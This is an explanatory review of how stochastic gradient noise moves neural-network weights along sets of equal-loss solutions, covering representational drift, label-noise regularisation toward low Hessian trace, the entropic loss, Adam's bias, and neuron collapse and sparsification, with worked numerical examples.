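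In Pashakhanloo and Koulakov's equations, this two-stage process depends strongly on the noise. When the weight decay strength γ is small, the squared displacement off the set is proportional to ηγ², where η is the learning rate. The part of the gradient that points along the set is proportional to the displacement times γ. The rate of drift per step is therefore proportional to η³γ⁴, so halving the learning rate slows the drift eightfold, and halving the weight decay slows it sixteenfold.

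The hidden representations of all inputs rotate together around the origin, like a rigid body. They stay within the same subspace of the hidden layer, even when the layer has many more dimensions than the input. Their lengths and the angles between them fluctuate as the weights leave the set and return, but the fluctuations average to zero. Representations of more frequent inputs drift more slowly, as in the experiments on smell.

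*Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations* (Pashakhanloo, 2025) showed in four kinds of network that inputs a network has learned to ignore can also keep drift going. Two of the networks learn by SGD: an autoencoder that squeezes its input through a narrow hidden layer, and a two-layer network that learns a linear map. The other two learn by Hebbian rules, which change a connection according to the joint activity of the two units it connects. One of these, Oja's rule, makes a network keep the directions in which its inputs vary most and discard the rest.

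In the simulation of Oja's rule, the network had 50 inputs and 30 outputs, so it kept 30 directions and discarded 20. Long after it had learned which directions to keep, its response to a given input continued to change, gradually losing any resemblance to the earlier response. The set of kept directions and the average strength of the responses remained stable. Only inputs with components in both the kept and discarded directions change the weights, because an input entirely in the kept directions requires no correction, and one entirely in the discarded directions produces no output and therefore no update.

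If every kept direction has variance 1 and every discarded direction has variance v, Pashakhanloo's formula for the rate at which two kept directions rotate into each other becomes

D = η³Nv²/8(1 − v),

where N is the number of discarded directions. Raising v from 0.2 to 0.4 makes the drift more than five times as fast. Raising N from 20 to 50 makes it two and a half times as fast, and with v = 0 it stops. Random noise applied directly to the weights produces drift with a different geometry and a different dependence on dimension. If noise acts along the solution set itself, without first having to push the weights off it, the rate is proportional to η² instead of η³.

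### Why rotation creates nothing new

These experiments show only one of the three grades of structural change, reorganisation. The network computes the same function throughout, apart from small fluctuations. It uses as many dimensions as before, so it hasn't become simpler, and it has gained no new computation. In a network that learned to navigate, late movement made the representations sparser, but that movement had a consistent direction, so it was not undirected drift.

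Drift produces nothing new in Pashakhanloo and Koulakov's network because of the symmetry of the minimum-loss set. Every point on the set is a rotated copy of every other, so the drift has no preferred destination and no point contains a computation that the others lack. A network could find something new by drifting only if the points on its minimum-loss set implemented different computations. But then the curvature and the noise would usually also differ from point to point, and the equations for slow motion along the set would generally include a push in some direction. Pashakhanloo's 2025 analysis does not cover this case because it assumes a late phase in which no systematic flow along the set remains.

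The weight w₃ from the earlier example has an input of zero in every training example, so its gradient is zero for each of them and minibatch noise can't move it. Drift in w₃ would change the function, but that drift would have to come from another source of noise.

It is also unclear how much of the rotation occurs in ordinary networks. A nonlinear activation function acts on each hidden unit separately, so rotating a hidden layer usually changes the output. Attention heads may be an exception, since a rotation of one of their matrices can cancel a rotation of another. Drift in a head could therefore change what a single unit responds to without changing the head's output.

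### Learning in the flat directions

The linear networks above had reached a minimum, so their flat directions were level. In larger networks, the loss may still slope along directions of low curvature. Song, Ahn and Yun (2024) tested this in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?* with the kind of experiment described earlier, which restricts updates to either the sharpest directions or all the others. They wanted to check the proposal in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace* that learning may take place in the few sharpest directions.

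Song and colleagues trained a small fully connected network on handwritten digits, a convolutional network on small photographs, and a transformer on sentences labelled by sentiment. They defined the sharp directions as those of highest curvature, one for each class, which gave ten for the image tasks and two for the sentences. All the other directions formed the bulk. They first trained each network with ordinary SGD until the running average of the fraction of the gradient's length in the sharp directions exceeded 95 per cent. They then restricted the updates, recalculating the sharp directions at every step.

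Here too, learning continued at its normal pace when updates were restricted to the bulk, even though this discarded most of each update. When updates were restricted to the sharp directions, learning stopped and the loss eventually began to rise slowly. Training accuracy was about 53 per cent for the convolutional network and 69 per cent for the transformer when the restriction began. Both were still far from a minimum, so their movement through the bulk was ordinary learning.

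A loss with two weights shows how the gradient can point so strongly in directions that contribute so little:

L = ½(1000x² + y²).

The steep walls soon bring x close to zero, but noise keeps pushing it slightly away. At x = 0.01 and y = 0.5, the gradient's x component is about 99.9 per cent of its length. Yet x contributes only 0.05 to the loss, while y contributes 0.125. The next noisy steps undo any progress along x, but progress along y lasts.

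Song and colleagues tested whether noise causes the alignment with the sharp directions by switching a network from SGD to the full gradient. The alignment disappeared almost at once, and it returned when they switched a network the other way. At the small learning rates of these experiments, training with and without noise followed nearly the same path through weight space, so the gradient alone was enough to carry the weights along the flat directions.

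Other experiments support the main point. *There is a Singularity in the Loss Landscape* (2022) had already compared single steps and found that the bulk part of the gradient consistently lowered the loss, while the sharp part left it about the same or raised it. In *BSFA* (2025), which proposes a faster training method, the speed of learning depended strongly on the size of the bulk updates but barely on the size of the sharp updates. *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD* (2026) found the same pattern when several machines train copies of a network and periodically average them. Sharp-only updates made the loss stall or diverge, while bulk-only updates kept pace with normal training.

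The sharp directions still matter for stability. *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* tried bulk-only training from the first step. This often matched SGD's accuracy, but frequently diverged early at larger learning rates. *Suspicious Alignment of SGD* (2026) shows that the step size determines whether a restricted update lowers the expected loss, and derives a separate condition for each kind of update. Sharp-only training therefore does not necessarily fail at every step size.

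*Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024) uses "bulk" for a different set of directions than Song and colleagues do. The training Jacobian describes how a small change in the starting weights affects the final weights, and its bulk consists of the directions in which such a change survives training almost unaltered. Training restricted to this bulk made no progress unless the subspace was very large, with about 4,000 dimensions. This result seems to contradict the findings above, but it concerns directions that training barely uses. Low curvature alone doesn't identify these directions, so they are better candidates for undirected drift than the bulk of Song and colleagues.

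### How slow descent can pass for drift

Language-model training offers a practical example of hidden descent. Some developers keep the learning rate high for most of a run and then lower it quickly. The loss stays relatively high during the long constant phase and drops sharply at the end. Wen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates*, explain this by comparing the loss landscape to a steep valley with a river running through it. They define the river as the line of points where the gradient runs along the flattest direction.

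In this analysis, the expected loss is the height of the river at the weights' current position, plus an amount proportional to the learning rate and the variance of the noise. A high learning rate moves the weights downstream faster but also bounces them higher up the valley's sides, which hides the progress. Lowering the learning rate reduces the bouncing and brings the loss down towards the level of the river.

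Suppose the walls of the valley have curvature 1, the river drops by 0.01 per unit of distance, the learning rate is 0.01, and the noise across the valley has a standard deviation of 10. In 10,000 steps, the weights move one unit downstream. The river's height falls by only 0.01, while bouncing between the walls makes the loss fluctuate by about 0.35. Even averages over thousands of steps would be too noisy to show the descent. Someone who saw only the loss curve and the moving weights could easily conclude that the network was drifting across level ground.

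An experimenter could test whether the weights are descending or drifting at a constant loss by copying the network at two points in the constant phase and lowering the learning rate on each copy. The later copy should end with the lower loss if the weights have been descending, and both copies should end with the same loss if they have only been drifting.

Wen and colleagues looked for the valley in GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights. They trained it at a constant learning rate and saved it after 20 billion and 25 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The loss formed a valley along the straight line between the two sets of weights. When they instead lowered the learning rate after 20 billion tokens, the loss fell smoothly along the line from that checkpoint to the new endpoint. These results are consistent with a network bouncing between steep walls, but a single line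 through weight space isn't enough to measure the slope of the river. Their theory also simplifies real networks by assuming that the river is one-dimensional and, when noise is present, straight.

They also suggest what a language model learns along the river. In an artificial language, each city has its own mix of residents' names, and a model has to predict a resident's name from the city. At the minimum, the total curvature for a city is 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities of its names. This is about 0.02 for a city where 99 per cent of residents are called Ken and the rest share one other name, and 0.5 for a city split evenly between two names. The loss is therefore about 25 times flatter for the nearly certain fact.

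Wen and colleagues propose that real text works in a similar way, with predictable facts along the river and ambiguous continuations on the steep sides. If they are right, the network learns facts as its weights move along flat directions during pretraining, and the weights move that way because doing so lowers the loss.

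## How can random noise push weights in a consistent direction?

The noise-driven push from the earlier toy valley example moves weights steadily along a set of minima with equal loss. Noise knocks the weights off this set, and where the valley widens in one direction, the gradient brings them back slightly further in that direction.

### Off the curve and back

In the two-weight network, the gradient of every example points along (w₂, w₁) or directly against it. This direction is at right angles to the curve of solutions w₁w₂ = 1, so noise can only push the weights straight off the curve. Suppose the weights are at (2, 0.5) and noise moves them by k times (w₂, w₁). With k = 0.1 they land at (2.05, 0.7), and with k = −0.1 they land at (1.95, 0.3), on the other side of the curve.

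Noise-free descent in small steps then carries them back without changing D = w₁² − w₂². D was 3.75 before the knock. After either knock it is 3.7125, so both return paths end at the same place, about (1.991, 0.502), slightly closer to the balanced point (1, 1). The general rule is that a knock of size k turns D into

D(1 − k²).

The valley walls are less steep closer to the balanced point. When noise knocks the weights up either wall, the downhill direction therefore points slightly towards the balanced point as well as back to the valley floor. Opposite knocks cancel across the curve of minima, but their effects along it add up because the push along the curve doesn't depend on the sign of the knock.

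Li and colleagues derive a rate of order η² per step, where η is the learning rate. Noise and the returning gradient balance when the weights are typically at a distance proportional to √η from the set of minima. The push along the valley depends on the square of that distance, so it is proportional to η, and each step multiplies it by η again. Travel along the valley therefore takes about 1/η² steps, while the balance across it takes only about 1/η steps to establish. With η = 0.001, the weights need roughly a thousand steps to settle into the valley and a million to travel along it.

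### What label noise minimises

Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*, worked out where the push leads when the noise comes from the labels. They considered a network that already fits all its training data and asked whether SGD with label noise would stay near its current weights. It stays only if no small move along the zero-loss set would reduce, to first order, the quantity

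(1/n) Σ ‖∇h(xᵢ)‖²,

where h(xᵢ) is the network's output on example i and the gradient is taken with respect to the weights. This measures how strongly the outputs react to small changes in the weights.

For a network that fits its data exactly under squared loss, the same quantity is proportional to the trace of the Hessian, the sum of its eigenvalues. In the two-weight network with inputs of variance 1, the trace is w₁² + w₂². It equals 4.25 at (2, 0.5) and 2 at (1, 1).

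The sum of the curvatures appears, and not some other combination of them, because of a special property of label noise. In a sharp direction the gradient pulls the weights back harder, but label noise also knocks them about harder, in the same proportion. The weights end up equally spread out in every curved direction. Each direction then contributes to the push according to how fast its curvature changes along the set, with the same weighting for all of them, so the total follows the sum. For small learning rates, the average step along the set is

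−(η²σ²/4B) ∇tr(H),

where σ² is the variance of the label noise, B is the batch size, tr(H) is the trace of the Hessian, and ∇ counts only directions along the set.

Blanc and colleagues' proof assumes squared loss, bounded and independent label errors, and a network whose output varies smoothly with its weights. The proof is also local. It covers about η^(−1.6) steps, where η is the learning rate, and over those steps the weights move a distance of order η^0.4, which approaches zero as η does. Ignoring constant factors, η = 0.001 gives about 63,000 steps and a distance of about 0.06.

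Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, extended this analysis to longer periods of training by linking many such short stretches together. They proved that SGD with label noise behaves like descent on a regularised loss L + λR, with λ = ησ²/B. At small learning rates, R is a quarter of the trace, which agrees with the formula above. At larger ones, a direction with curvature h contributes −ln(1 − ηh/2)/(2η) instead of h/4. This contribution exceeds h/4 by under 3 per cent when ηh = 0.1 but by 39 per cent when ηh = 1, and it grows without limit as ηh approaches 2, where gradient descent becomes unstable. Large learning rates therefore penalise the sharpest directions disproportionately. Momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, strengthens the effect tenfold at its common setting of 0.9.

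The guarantee is weaker than the title may suggest. It applies only when training starts near a zero-loss solution, and it ensures only that the run will at some time pass close to a point where the regularised loss is nearly level. That point needn't be the flattest solution, or even close to it.

Li and colleagues' theorem describes the entire path over about 1/η² steps, in the limit of a vanishing learning rate. As in the calculation with D, they track the point that noise-free descent would reach from the current weights, rather than the weights themselves. They assume that the minimisers form a smooth surface, that descent from nearby points leads back to it, and that the loss curves upward in every direction leading off it. The last condition excludes minima like the quartic one in the first section. Under label noise, the random part of the motion along the surface disappears in this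 limit, and the weights flow smoothly in the direction that lowers the trace. Li and colleagues apply this flow to obtain their result on linear models with few relevant inputs.

### Other noise and other optimisers

Label noise is unusual because the motion it causes has no random part. Li and colleagues' theorem also covers noise of any other shape, which can cause random motion. Noise along the minimum-loss set produces a random walk, while noise across it produces a push. Noise of equal strength in all directions produces both. Its push favours a small sum of the logarithms of the non-zero curvatures, rather than a small trace. In the two-weight network this push is too weak to hold the weights near the balanced point, which is why D wandered without limit when Ziyin and colleagues injected such noise.

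Noise can also push the weights in a definite direction at every point without moving them toward any fixed target. For general noise, Damian and colleagues find that the push at any one point reduces a weighted sum of curvatures, but the coefficients in that sum change as the weights move. They constructed an example in which minibatch SGD cycles forever.

Most large models are trained with Adam, an optimiser that divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the typical size of that weight's gradient. *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* (Li, Wen and Lyu, 2025) extends the slow-motion analysis to Adam, again over about 1/η² steps. Under label noise, Adam reduces the sum of the square roots of the Hessian's diagonal entries, whereas SGD reduces the sum of the entries themselves. In the two-weight network, Adam therefore reduces |w₁| + |w₂| instead of w₁² + w₂², but it still ends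 at the balanced point on the curve.

In other models, SGD and Adam drift towards different solutions. Take a linear model that builds each coefficient as the difference of two squared weights. On suitably scaled inputs, SGD's measure is the sum of the coefficients' absolute sizes, and Adam's is the sum of the square roots of those sizes. A single coefficient of 1 and four coefficients of ¼ are equally good by SGD's measure, but the four score twice as high, and so worse, by Adam's. In the paper's experiments with such models, Adam recovered sparse solutions from less data than SGD needed. It had no such advantage in deep matrix factorisation, probably because its measure doesn't favour low-rank matrices. The paper also cites an analysis by Cattaneo and colleagues in which Adam without gradient noise, at its usual settings, tends towards sharper solutions. The preferred points in a minimum-loss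 set can therefore depend on the optimiser as well as on the loss and the data.

### The entropic loss

A second explanation of the push starts from the finite size of the training steps. Infinitely small steps would follow a smooth path downhill, but a real step departs from that path because it keeps the direction set by the gradient at its starting point. Backward error analysis, a technique from numerical mathematics, gives a slightly altered loss whose smooth path matches the real steps more closely. For descent on the full gradient, the altered loss has an extra term, (η/4)‖∇L‖². If one step in a parabolic valley leaves 90 per cent of the distance to the bottom, smooth descent for the same length of time would leave 90.5 per cent on the original loss and 90.03 per cent on the altered loss.

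Doing this for every minibatch and averaging the results gives the entropic loss:

F = L + (η/4)·E‖minibatch gradient‖².

Ziyin, Xu and Chuang named it the entropic loss in 2025. The expected squared gradient is the squared length of the full gradient plus the variance of the gradient noise. On a minimum-loss set the full gradient is zero, so only the noise variance is left, and the entropic loss predicts that the weights will move to where the noise is weakest. When label noise is equally strong on every output and the loss is half the squared error, the extra term equals (ησ²/4B)·tr(H), which agrees with the theorems about the trace.

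Arditi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the identity*, tested the prediction on networks simple enough to solve by hand. The smallest is the two-weight network with loss (x + ε − w₁w₂x)², where the target is the input x plus a random error ε, and x and ε each have variance 1. Each training step uses a fresh example. The population loss, the average over all possible data, is 1 everywhere on the curve w₁w₂ = 1, because only the label errors contribute to it there. The expected squared gradient on the curve is 4(w₁² + w₂²), which is 17 at (2, 0.5) and 8 at (1, 1). With η = 0.01 and a batch size of 1, the extra term in the entropic loss therefore falls from 0.0425 to 0.02 between these points.

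That drop of 0.0225 is small compared with a loss of 1, but nothing else distinguishes the two solutions on the curve. In Arditi and colleagues' simulations, SGD quickly reached the curve and then moved slowly along it to (1, 1), or to (−1, −1) if it had landed on the other branch. According to the rule for D, each step shrinks D by about 4η², or 0.04 per cent, so D halves in roughly 1,700 steps. But an error in the product w₁w₂ halves in about eight steps when the weights are near (2, 0.5).

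### A grain of pollen

An informal argument for the same tendency is based on an analogy between the weights and a grain of pollen in water. Water molecules jostle the grain at random, more strongly where the water is warmer. The grain moves more slowly in cool regions and takes longer to leave them, so it spends more of its time there. If SGD is also a random walk whose noise varies with position, the weights should spend more time where gradient noise is low. The accompanying formula gives a bias proportional to η/B and to the rate at which the covariance of the gradients changes with position.

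Whether slow movement causes crowding depends on what sets the pace of each move. Air molecules that enter a pile of rocks have trouble getting out, but the air between the rocks is no denser than the air in the rest of the room, because molecules have just as much trouble getting in. Crowding does occur for a walker that is equally likely to go left or right, and that waits one second before each move in a noisy region and two seconds in a quiet one. The wait depends only on where the walker is now, so it spends twice as long at each quiet spot as at each noisy one. SGD is more like this walker than like the air, since it computes the gradient at the current weights, not at the weights it is about to reach.

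Even if that reply succeeds, spending more time in quiet places isn't the same as being pushed towards them, because the walker's average position doesn't change from one move to the next, however much the waiting times vary. The pollen picture also needs noise that moves the weights along the minimum-loss set, and the two-weight network has none. The formula still gives exactly the same push there as the entropic loss, because it accounts for changes in both the direction and the strength of the noise, so it seems to be a better guide than the pollen picture.

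If the network fits every example exactly and nothing sustains the noise, the noise is equally low at every solution, so the argument can't predict which solutions the weights will drift toward. Supporters have also suggested that low-noise regions might contain modular networks, whose parts mirror separate parts of the environment. The formula doesn't show this, and the argument came without experiments.

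### Many ways to leave the input unchanged

Arditi and colleagues' larger networks also have to return their input, but they use matrices in place of single weights. Each layer passes its input along a direct connection and adds a learned correction. One obvious solution is to make every correction zero. In other solutions, the first layer's direct connection and correction together apply any invertible matrix W₁, and the second layer applies its inverse. All these solutions compute the same function.

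Suppose now that the label errors are larger in some coordinates than in others. Let the first layer stretch one coordinate by a factor s and the second shrink it by 1/s, and let λ be the variance of the errors in that coordinate. Up to a common factor, the coordinate contributes

s² + λ/s²

to the entropic term. The s² comes from the second layer, whose gradient is larger when it receives a larger signal. The λ/s² comes from the first layer, whose gradient depends on the label error as it passes back through the second. The sum is smallest when s⁴ = λ. In matrix terms, the singular values of the first layer, which are the factors by which it stretches its principal directions, should be the fourth roots of the noise variances.

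With variances of 1.6 and 0.4, the formula gives stretches of about 1.12 and 0.80. The total for the two coordinates is about 3.79 at this predicted solution and 4 at the zero-correction solution, where both stretches equal 1. This 5 per cent difference affects SGD. In networks with 16 coordinates, the learned singular values closely followed the fourth-root law.

The example also shows that a solution with low noise need not be the flattest. The zero-correction solution is the flattest in the set, as measured by the trace of the Hessian, and the predicted solution for variances of 1.6 and 0.4 is about 7 per cent sharper. A network that started at the flattest point would therefore move away from it. Arditi and colleagues cite a 2026 analysis in which Xu and co-authors also conclude that unequal label noise can lead SGD to a sharper solution. It is fair to say that SGD prefers flat minima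 only when the noise has the same shape as the curvature.

When all coordinates are equally noisy, the law requires every stretch to be 1 but allows any rotation of the hidden representation. In 16 runs of two million steps each, the learned layers were close to pure rotations, and the rotation varied across runs. Representations in Pashakhanloo and Koulakov's network had the same kind of freedom and drifted within it without direction.

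Weight decay removes the freedom. Here it acts on the corrections, so it pulls each layer towards leaving its input unchanged, and with equal noise the network ends up near the zero-correction solution. With unequal noise, weight decay competes with the entropic term. If their coefficients are equal, the predicted stretches change from 1.12 and 0.80 to 1.09 and 0.88. Stronger decay brings them closer to 1, but no finite amount makes them exactly 1. Arditi and colleagues' trained networks matched the predicted compromise.

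In deeper networks, only the first and last layers show the effect. With three layers, the first layer follows the fourth-root law and the last follows its inverse, apart from a shared constant. The middle layer stretches every direction equally, by a factor of about 0.98 for variances of 1.6 and 0.4. Experiments with three, four and five layers agreed with the theory.

The theory failed one test, in which the inputs also had unequal variances and their principal directions were at an angle to those of the label noise. The learned matrices differed from the predicted ones, and smaller learning rates did not remove the discrepancy, so large steps did not cause it. One possible explanation is that the push in such cases does not follow the slope of any single quantity, as in Damian and colleagues' cycling example, but Arditi and colleagues leave the cause open. The results are also limited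 to linear networks trained with plain SGD at a constant learning rate.

### What kind of structure is this?

In the identity networks, the push changes what each layer does but not the function the network computes. This is reorganisation, the mildest of the three grades. The change is still meaningful, because the pattern of stretches in the first layer reflects which outputs were noisy. Someone inspecting the trained weights might mistake that pattern for part of the computation, although the second layer undoes it.

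With a small change to the network, noise simplifies it instead of reorganising it. Arditi and colleagues wrote each correction as a product of two matrices, AB, which doesn't alter the set of functions the network can compute. The gradient on A contains B as a factor, and the gradient on B contains A. If both matrices are zero, every example's gradient is zero whatever its label error, so the zero-correction solution is the only one completely free of noise. When both kinds of network started from the same non-zero corrections, the factored networks lost almost all of theirs without any weight decay, while the ordinary networks kept theirs. This resembles Ganguli's claim that SGD drives networks into simpler regions that it can't leave.

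The same collapse occurred with ReLU units, which output zero unless their input is positive. With equal label noise, the two corrections together were 87 per cent of the size of the input in the ordinary network and 0.3 per cent in the factored one. Both networks returned the input with an error below 1 per cent, so the noise had switched off parts of the factored network that the task didn't need.

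When training examples are limited, the push can also change the function the network computes, because solutions that agree on the training data may differ elsewhere. Blanc and colleagues trained small ReLU networks to fit a curve through 12 points. Without label noise, five random starts produced five different curves through the points. With label noise, ten random starts produced similar, simpler curves that were straight wherever the points lay in a line. In one run with label noise, the training error fell almost to zero first, and the curve straightened only much later. Its final length was about 4.3, compared with 5.2 for a network trained without label noise.

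The same order of events occurred in a problem where the model must reconstruct a 100 × 100 matrix of rank 5 from 2,500 measurements. The model soon fitted the measurements with or without label noise. The error on new measurements stayed large without the noise but fell to zero with it, over a period that grew as 1/η² as the learning rate η shrank. The model found the underlying matrix by moving among solutions that already fitted its data. Its predictions improved because it discarded complexity, not because it built a circuit.

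Damian and colleagues tested a more realistic case. They started ResNet-18 from solutions that correctly classified every training image in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, but did badly on new images. One starting point had 48 per cent test accuracy because the network had first memorised random labels. They then continued training without weight decay, randomly flipping a fifth of the labels at every step. The network moved to flatter solutions, and its test accuracy came within one percentage point of what SGD reaches from an ordinary random start.

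A change that large might well involve new features, but the experiment measured only accuracy and curvature, so it can't show what the network gained internally. The push may also have caused only part of the change. Flipping labels penalises very confident predictions, so a network with near-zero loss on the clean labels is no longer at a minimum once the flipping starts. Some of its early movement must have been ordinary descent on the new loss.

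## What does the noise-driven push do to learned features?

Diagonal linear networks make it easy to see what noise does to features, because each feature in them is a single number. They consist of many copies of the two-weight network side by side. In the form that García Malaxechebarría, Paquette and colleagues (2026) study in *High-dimensional Limit of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks*, each input xᵢ has two weights, uᵢ and vᵢ. Apart from a scaling factor, the prediction is

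Σ uᵢvᵢxᵢ.

The product uᵢvᵢ is the coefficient of input i. If it is zero, that input does not affect the network's output. A solution is sparse if few of its coefficients are non-zero.

### How noise selects inputs

With fewer examples than inputs, many sets of coefficients usually fit the data equally well. Suppose there are three inputs and two training examples, (1.41, 0, 1) and (0, 1.41, 1), both with target 1. The network can fit them with the third input alone, using a coefficient of 1. It can also use the first two inputs, with coefficients of about 0.71, or a mixture of all three. For balanced weights, the trace of the Hessian is twice the sum of the coefficients' sizes, which is 2 for the solution that uses only the third input and 2.83 for the one that uses the first two. Label noise lowers the trace, so it should move the network to the sparse solution, which uses only the third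 input.

The coefficients start at 0.70, 0.70 and 0.01. A label error changes uᵢ in proportion to vᵢ and vᵢ in proportion to uᵢ, so when the two are equal, it multiplies both by the same factor. A 10 per cent increase followed by a 10 per cent decrease leaves 99 per cent of a weight, so the noise slowly shrinks every weight. The predictions then fall short of their targets, and the loss gradient raises the weights again. At first, for every 1 per cent that the noise removes from each weight, the gradient restores about 1 per cent on the first two inputs and 1.4 per cent on the third, because the third input contributes to the predictions for both examples. So the third coefficient grows from 0.01 towards 1 while the other two shrink. Apart from the jitter, the loss stays at its minimum throughout.

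Noise of equal strength in all directions perturbs a zero weight as much as any other, so it keeps bringing unused inputs back into use. In 2021, HaoChen and co-authors compared this kind of noise with noise that depends on the weights, in a model of this type. *Stochastic Collapse* (Chen, Kunin and colleagues, 2023) summarises the result as showing that weight-dependent noise biases training towards solutions where the noise is weak, while spherical Gaussian noise does not.

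Chen and colleagues also cite a 2021 paper by Pesme and co-authors, in which ordinary stochastic gradients push diagonal linear networks towards sparse solutions. But Woodworth and co-authors found the same preference without noise, in gradient descent from very small starting weights. The most useful coefficients grow fastest and fit the data before the others become large.

Large learning rates strengthen the effect of noise. Chen and colleagues cite an observation by Andriushchenko and co-authors that long training with large steps keeps SGD high in the loss landscape, where the bias towards sparsity is stronger. García Malaxechebarría and colleagues cite experiments suggesting that large steps don't produce sparse features without noise. They also cite a theoretical result for diagonal networks, in which large steps help SGD but harm noise-free gradient descent.

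A network held at high loss is not on a minimum-loss set, so the gradient is still changing its features. García Malaxechebarría and colleagues' own analysis suggests that this is usually the case when the labels are clean. They prove that, for a continuous approximation of SGD with small enough steps, the loss falls to zero exponentially fast with high probability. The gradient noise in their model is proportional to the remaining error, so it disappears along with the loss. Without label noise, most of the selection must therefore happen while the network is still fitting its data.

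### Neurons that SGD can't revive

Larger networks can lose whole neurons. Ganguli's claim that SGD drives networks into simpler regions comes from his work with Chen and colleagues, who describe two ways a neuron can get stuck.

A neuron is dead when its bias and all its incoming and outgoing weights are zero. If the activation function maps zero to zero, as most modern ones do, every gradient on these weights is also zero, so no minibatch can move them at any learning rate. The reason is the same as in Arditi and colleagues' factored networks. Two neurons can also become duplicates, with identical incoming and outgoing weights. Both then receive the same gradient from every minibatch, so they remain copies and the network has one fewer independent neuron.

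Chen and colleagues call these regions invariant sets. A network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons has 200 invariant sets in which a particular neuron is dead, and 9,900 in which a particular pair are duplicates.

The fact that SGD can't leave such a set doesn't explain why it would enter one. In one dimension, with the set at θ = 0, Chen and colleagues' theory predicts that the set attracts nearby weights when

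L″(0) + ½D″(0) > 0.

Here L″(0) is the curvature of the loss, and D″(0) measures how quickly the noise grows with distance from the set. D is proportional to η/B, the ratio of learning rate to batch size. Since the noise is zero on the set and can only grow away from it, the noise term is never negative. With enough noise, the set can attract weights even when L″(0) is negative and the loss falls as the weights move away.

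For example, suppose the gradient enlarges a small weight by 0.3 per cent per step, while noise adds or subtracts 10 per cent at random. In a typical run, the weight shrinks by about 0.2 per cent per step and falls to 14 per cent of its starting size after 1,000 steps. Its average over many runs grows twentyfold in the same time, but only because the weight grows far more than that in a few rare runs.

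Chen and colleagues simulated the noise-driven push with the loss ¼(θ² − 1.5)², which has a local maximum at zero and a minimum on either side. The weights gathered around the minima when the noise was weak, but collapsed to zero when it was strong. Gradient descent alone would move them away from zero, so only noise can have caused the collapse.

The same thing can happen to the modes of a two-layer linear network. A mode can't grow when its strength in the data is below ηζ²/2, where η is the learning rate and ζ is the strength of the noise. In experiments with an eight-mode "teacher" network that produced noisy training labels, "student" networks trained with more noise made better predictions on new data. This noise had kept them from learning weak patterns, many of which came from errors in the labels. Lowering the learning rate reduced the threshold and allowed the suppressed modes to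 grow again, but the weak ones took longest to recover. The noise would also suppress a weak mode that reflects a real pattern.

Chen and colleagues also looked for collapse in two image classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-18. They replaced the ReLU units with smoother ones because ReLU has additional symmetries that would have complicated the analysis. They counted a neuron as vanished if the norm of its weights was below a tenth of the largest in its layer, and two neurons as identical if their weights differed by less than a tenth of their norms. After 100,000 steps for VGG-16 and a million for ResNet-18, several layers contained large clusters of nearly identical neurons.

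Higher learning rates generally left fewer independent neurons, as the theory predicts. The theory also predicts that smaller batches have the same effect, but changing the batch size produced an irregular pattern. Chen and colleagues suggest that how they sampled examples and randomly altered images may have interfered.

Weight decay is a more serious complication, because all these runs used it, at a strength of 0.0005. It shrinks any difference between two neurons that the gradient doesn't maintain. Over 100,000 steps, decay alone would reduce such a difference to 0.7 per cent of its original size at a learning rate of 0.1, and to 61 per cent at 0.01. Momentum, which these runs also used, makes both figures smaller. Raising the learning rate therefore strengthens weight decay as well as noise. Chen and colleagues conjecture that noise has the same average effect on each mode of their linear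 network as weight decay of strength ηζ²/2.

Another experiment gives better evidence for noise because it varied only the fraction of randomly changed labels, keeping the learning rate and weight decay fixed. More label noise left fewer independent neurons. But the experiment doesn't completely isolate the push, because wrong labels also change the average loss and may weaken the gradient that keeps little-used neurons in place.

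With a learning rate of 0.1, training loss and test accuracy had stopped improving by about 10,000 steps, but the neurons continued to merge. Chen and colleagues lowered the rate to 0.01 after 10,000, 20,000 or 40,000 steps. Networks that had spent longer at the high rate had fewer independent neurons when the rate was lowered, and they ended with higher test accuracy. The networks became simpler, but not necessarily at constant loss, because a high learning rate can hide slow descent, as in Wen and colleagues' river valley.

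### Activity that grows sparser after learning

Ratzon, Derdikman and Barak (2024), in *Representational drift as a result of implicit regularization*, trained the navigation network mentioned earlier without weight decay or any other explicit penalty. The network had one hidden layer and learned to predict what an agent would see next as it moved along a corridor with textured walls. They used the full gradient and added Gaussian noise to every update, so none of the noise came from minibatches. The network soon reached a low loss, and many of its hidden units responded to particular places in the corridor.

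Training then continued for much longer. The loss stayed roughly level, but the share of units that responded to any input gradually fell, and the remaining units became more specific. Ratzon and colleagues measured this specificity with spatial information, which is high when a unit's activity reveals a lot about the agent's position. On the usual definition, a unit that is equally active everywhere carries 0 bits, one active in only half the corridor carries 1 bit, and one active in only a quarter carries 2 bits.

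Ratzon and colleagues ran 1,151 simulations with different tasks, activation functions and learning rules. In nearly all of them, a much slower directed change followed the fast phase of learning. Under plain gradient descent without noise, nothing changed after the loss converged. This is the cleanest control among these studies, and it shows that the gradient alone did not make the activity sparser. Adam and RMSprop, two optimisers that rescale each weight's steps, produced sparse activity without added noise. Ratzon and colleagues suggest that the rescaling acts as noise near a minimum.

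They attribute the loss of units to the kind of flatness each type of noise favours. Gaussian noise on the weights favours a small sum of the logarithms of the curvatures. Because the logarithm of a number falls without limit as the number approaches zero, this noise mainly drives small curvatures to zero, and silencing a unit makes several curvatures zero. Label noise instead lowers the trace, which is the sum of the curvatures themselves. In the simulations with label noise, units responded to fewer inputs, but far fewer units fell silent than with Gaussian noise.

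This seems to contradict HaoChen and co-authors' finding that spherical noise doesn't favour sparse solutions. The ReLU units in Ratzon and colleagues' main network may explain the difference. In a diagonal linear network, a coefficient is zero only if one of its weights is exactly zero, so almost any perturbation makes the network use that input again. A ReLU unit outputs zero over a whole range of weight settings, so small changes within that range don't affect its output.

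The change was mainly a simplification, since fewer units performed the same task. The remaining units also became more sharply tuned, which counts as reorganisation. But many units already responded to particular places when the slow phase began, and Ratzon and colleagues don't report any new ability.

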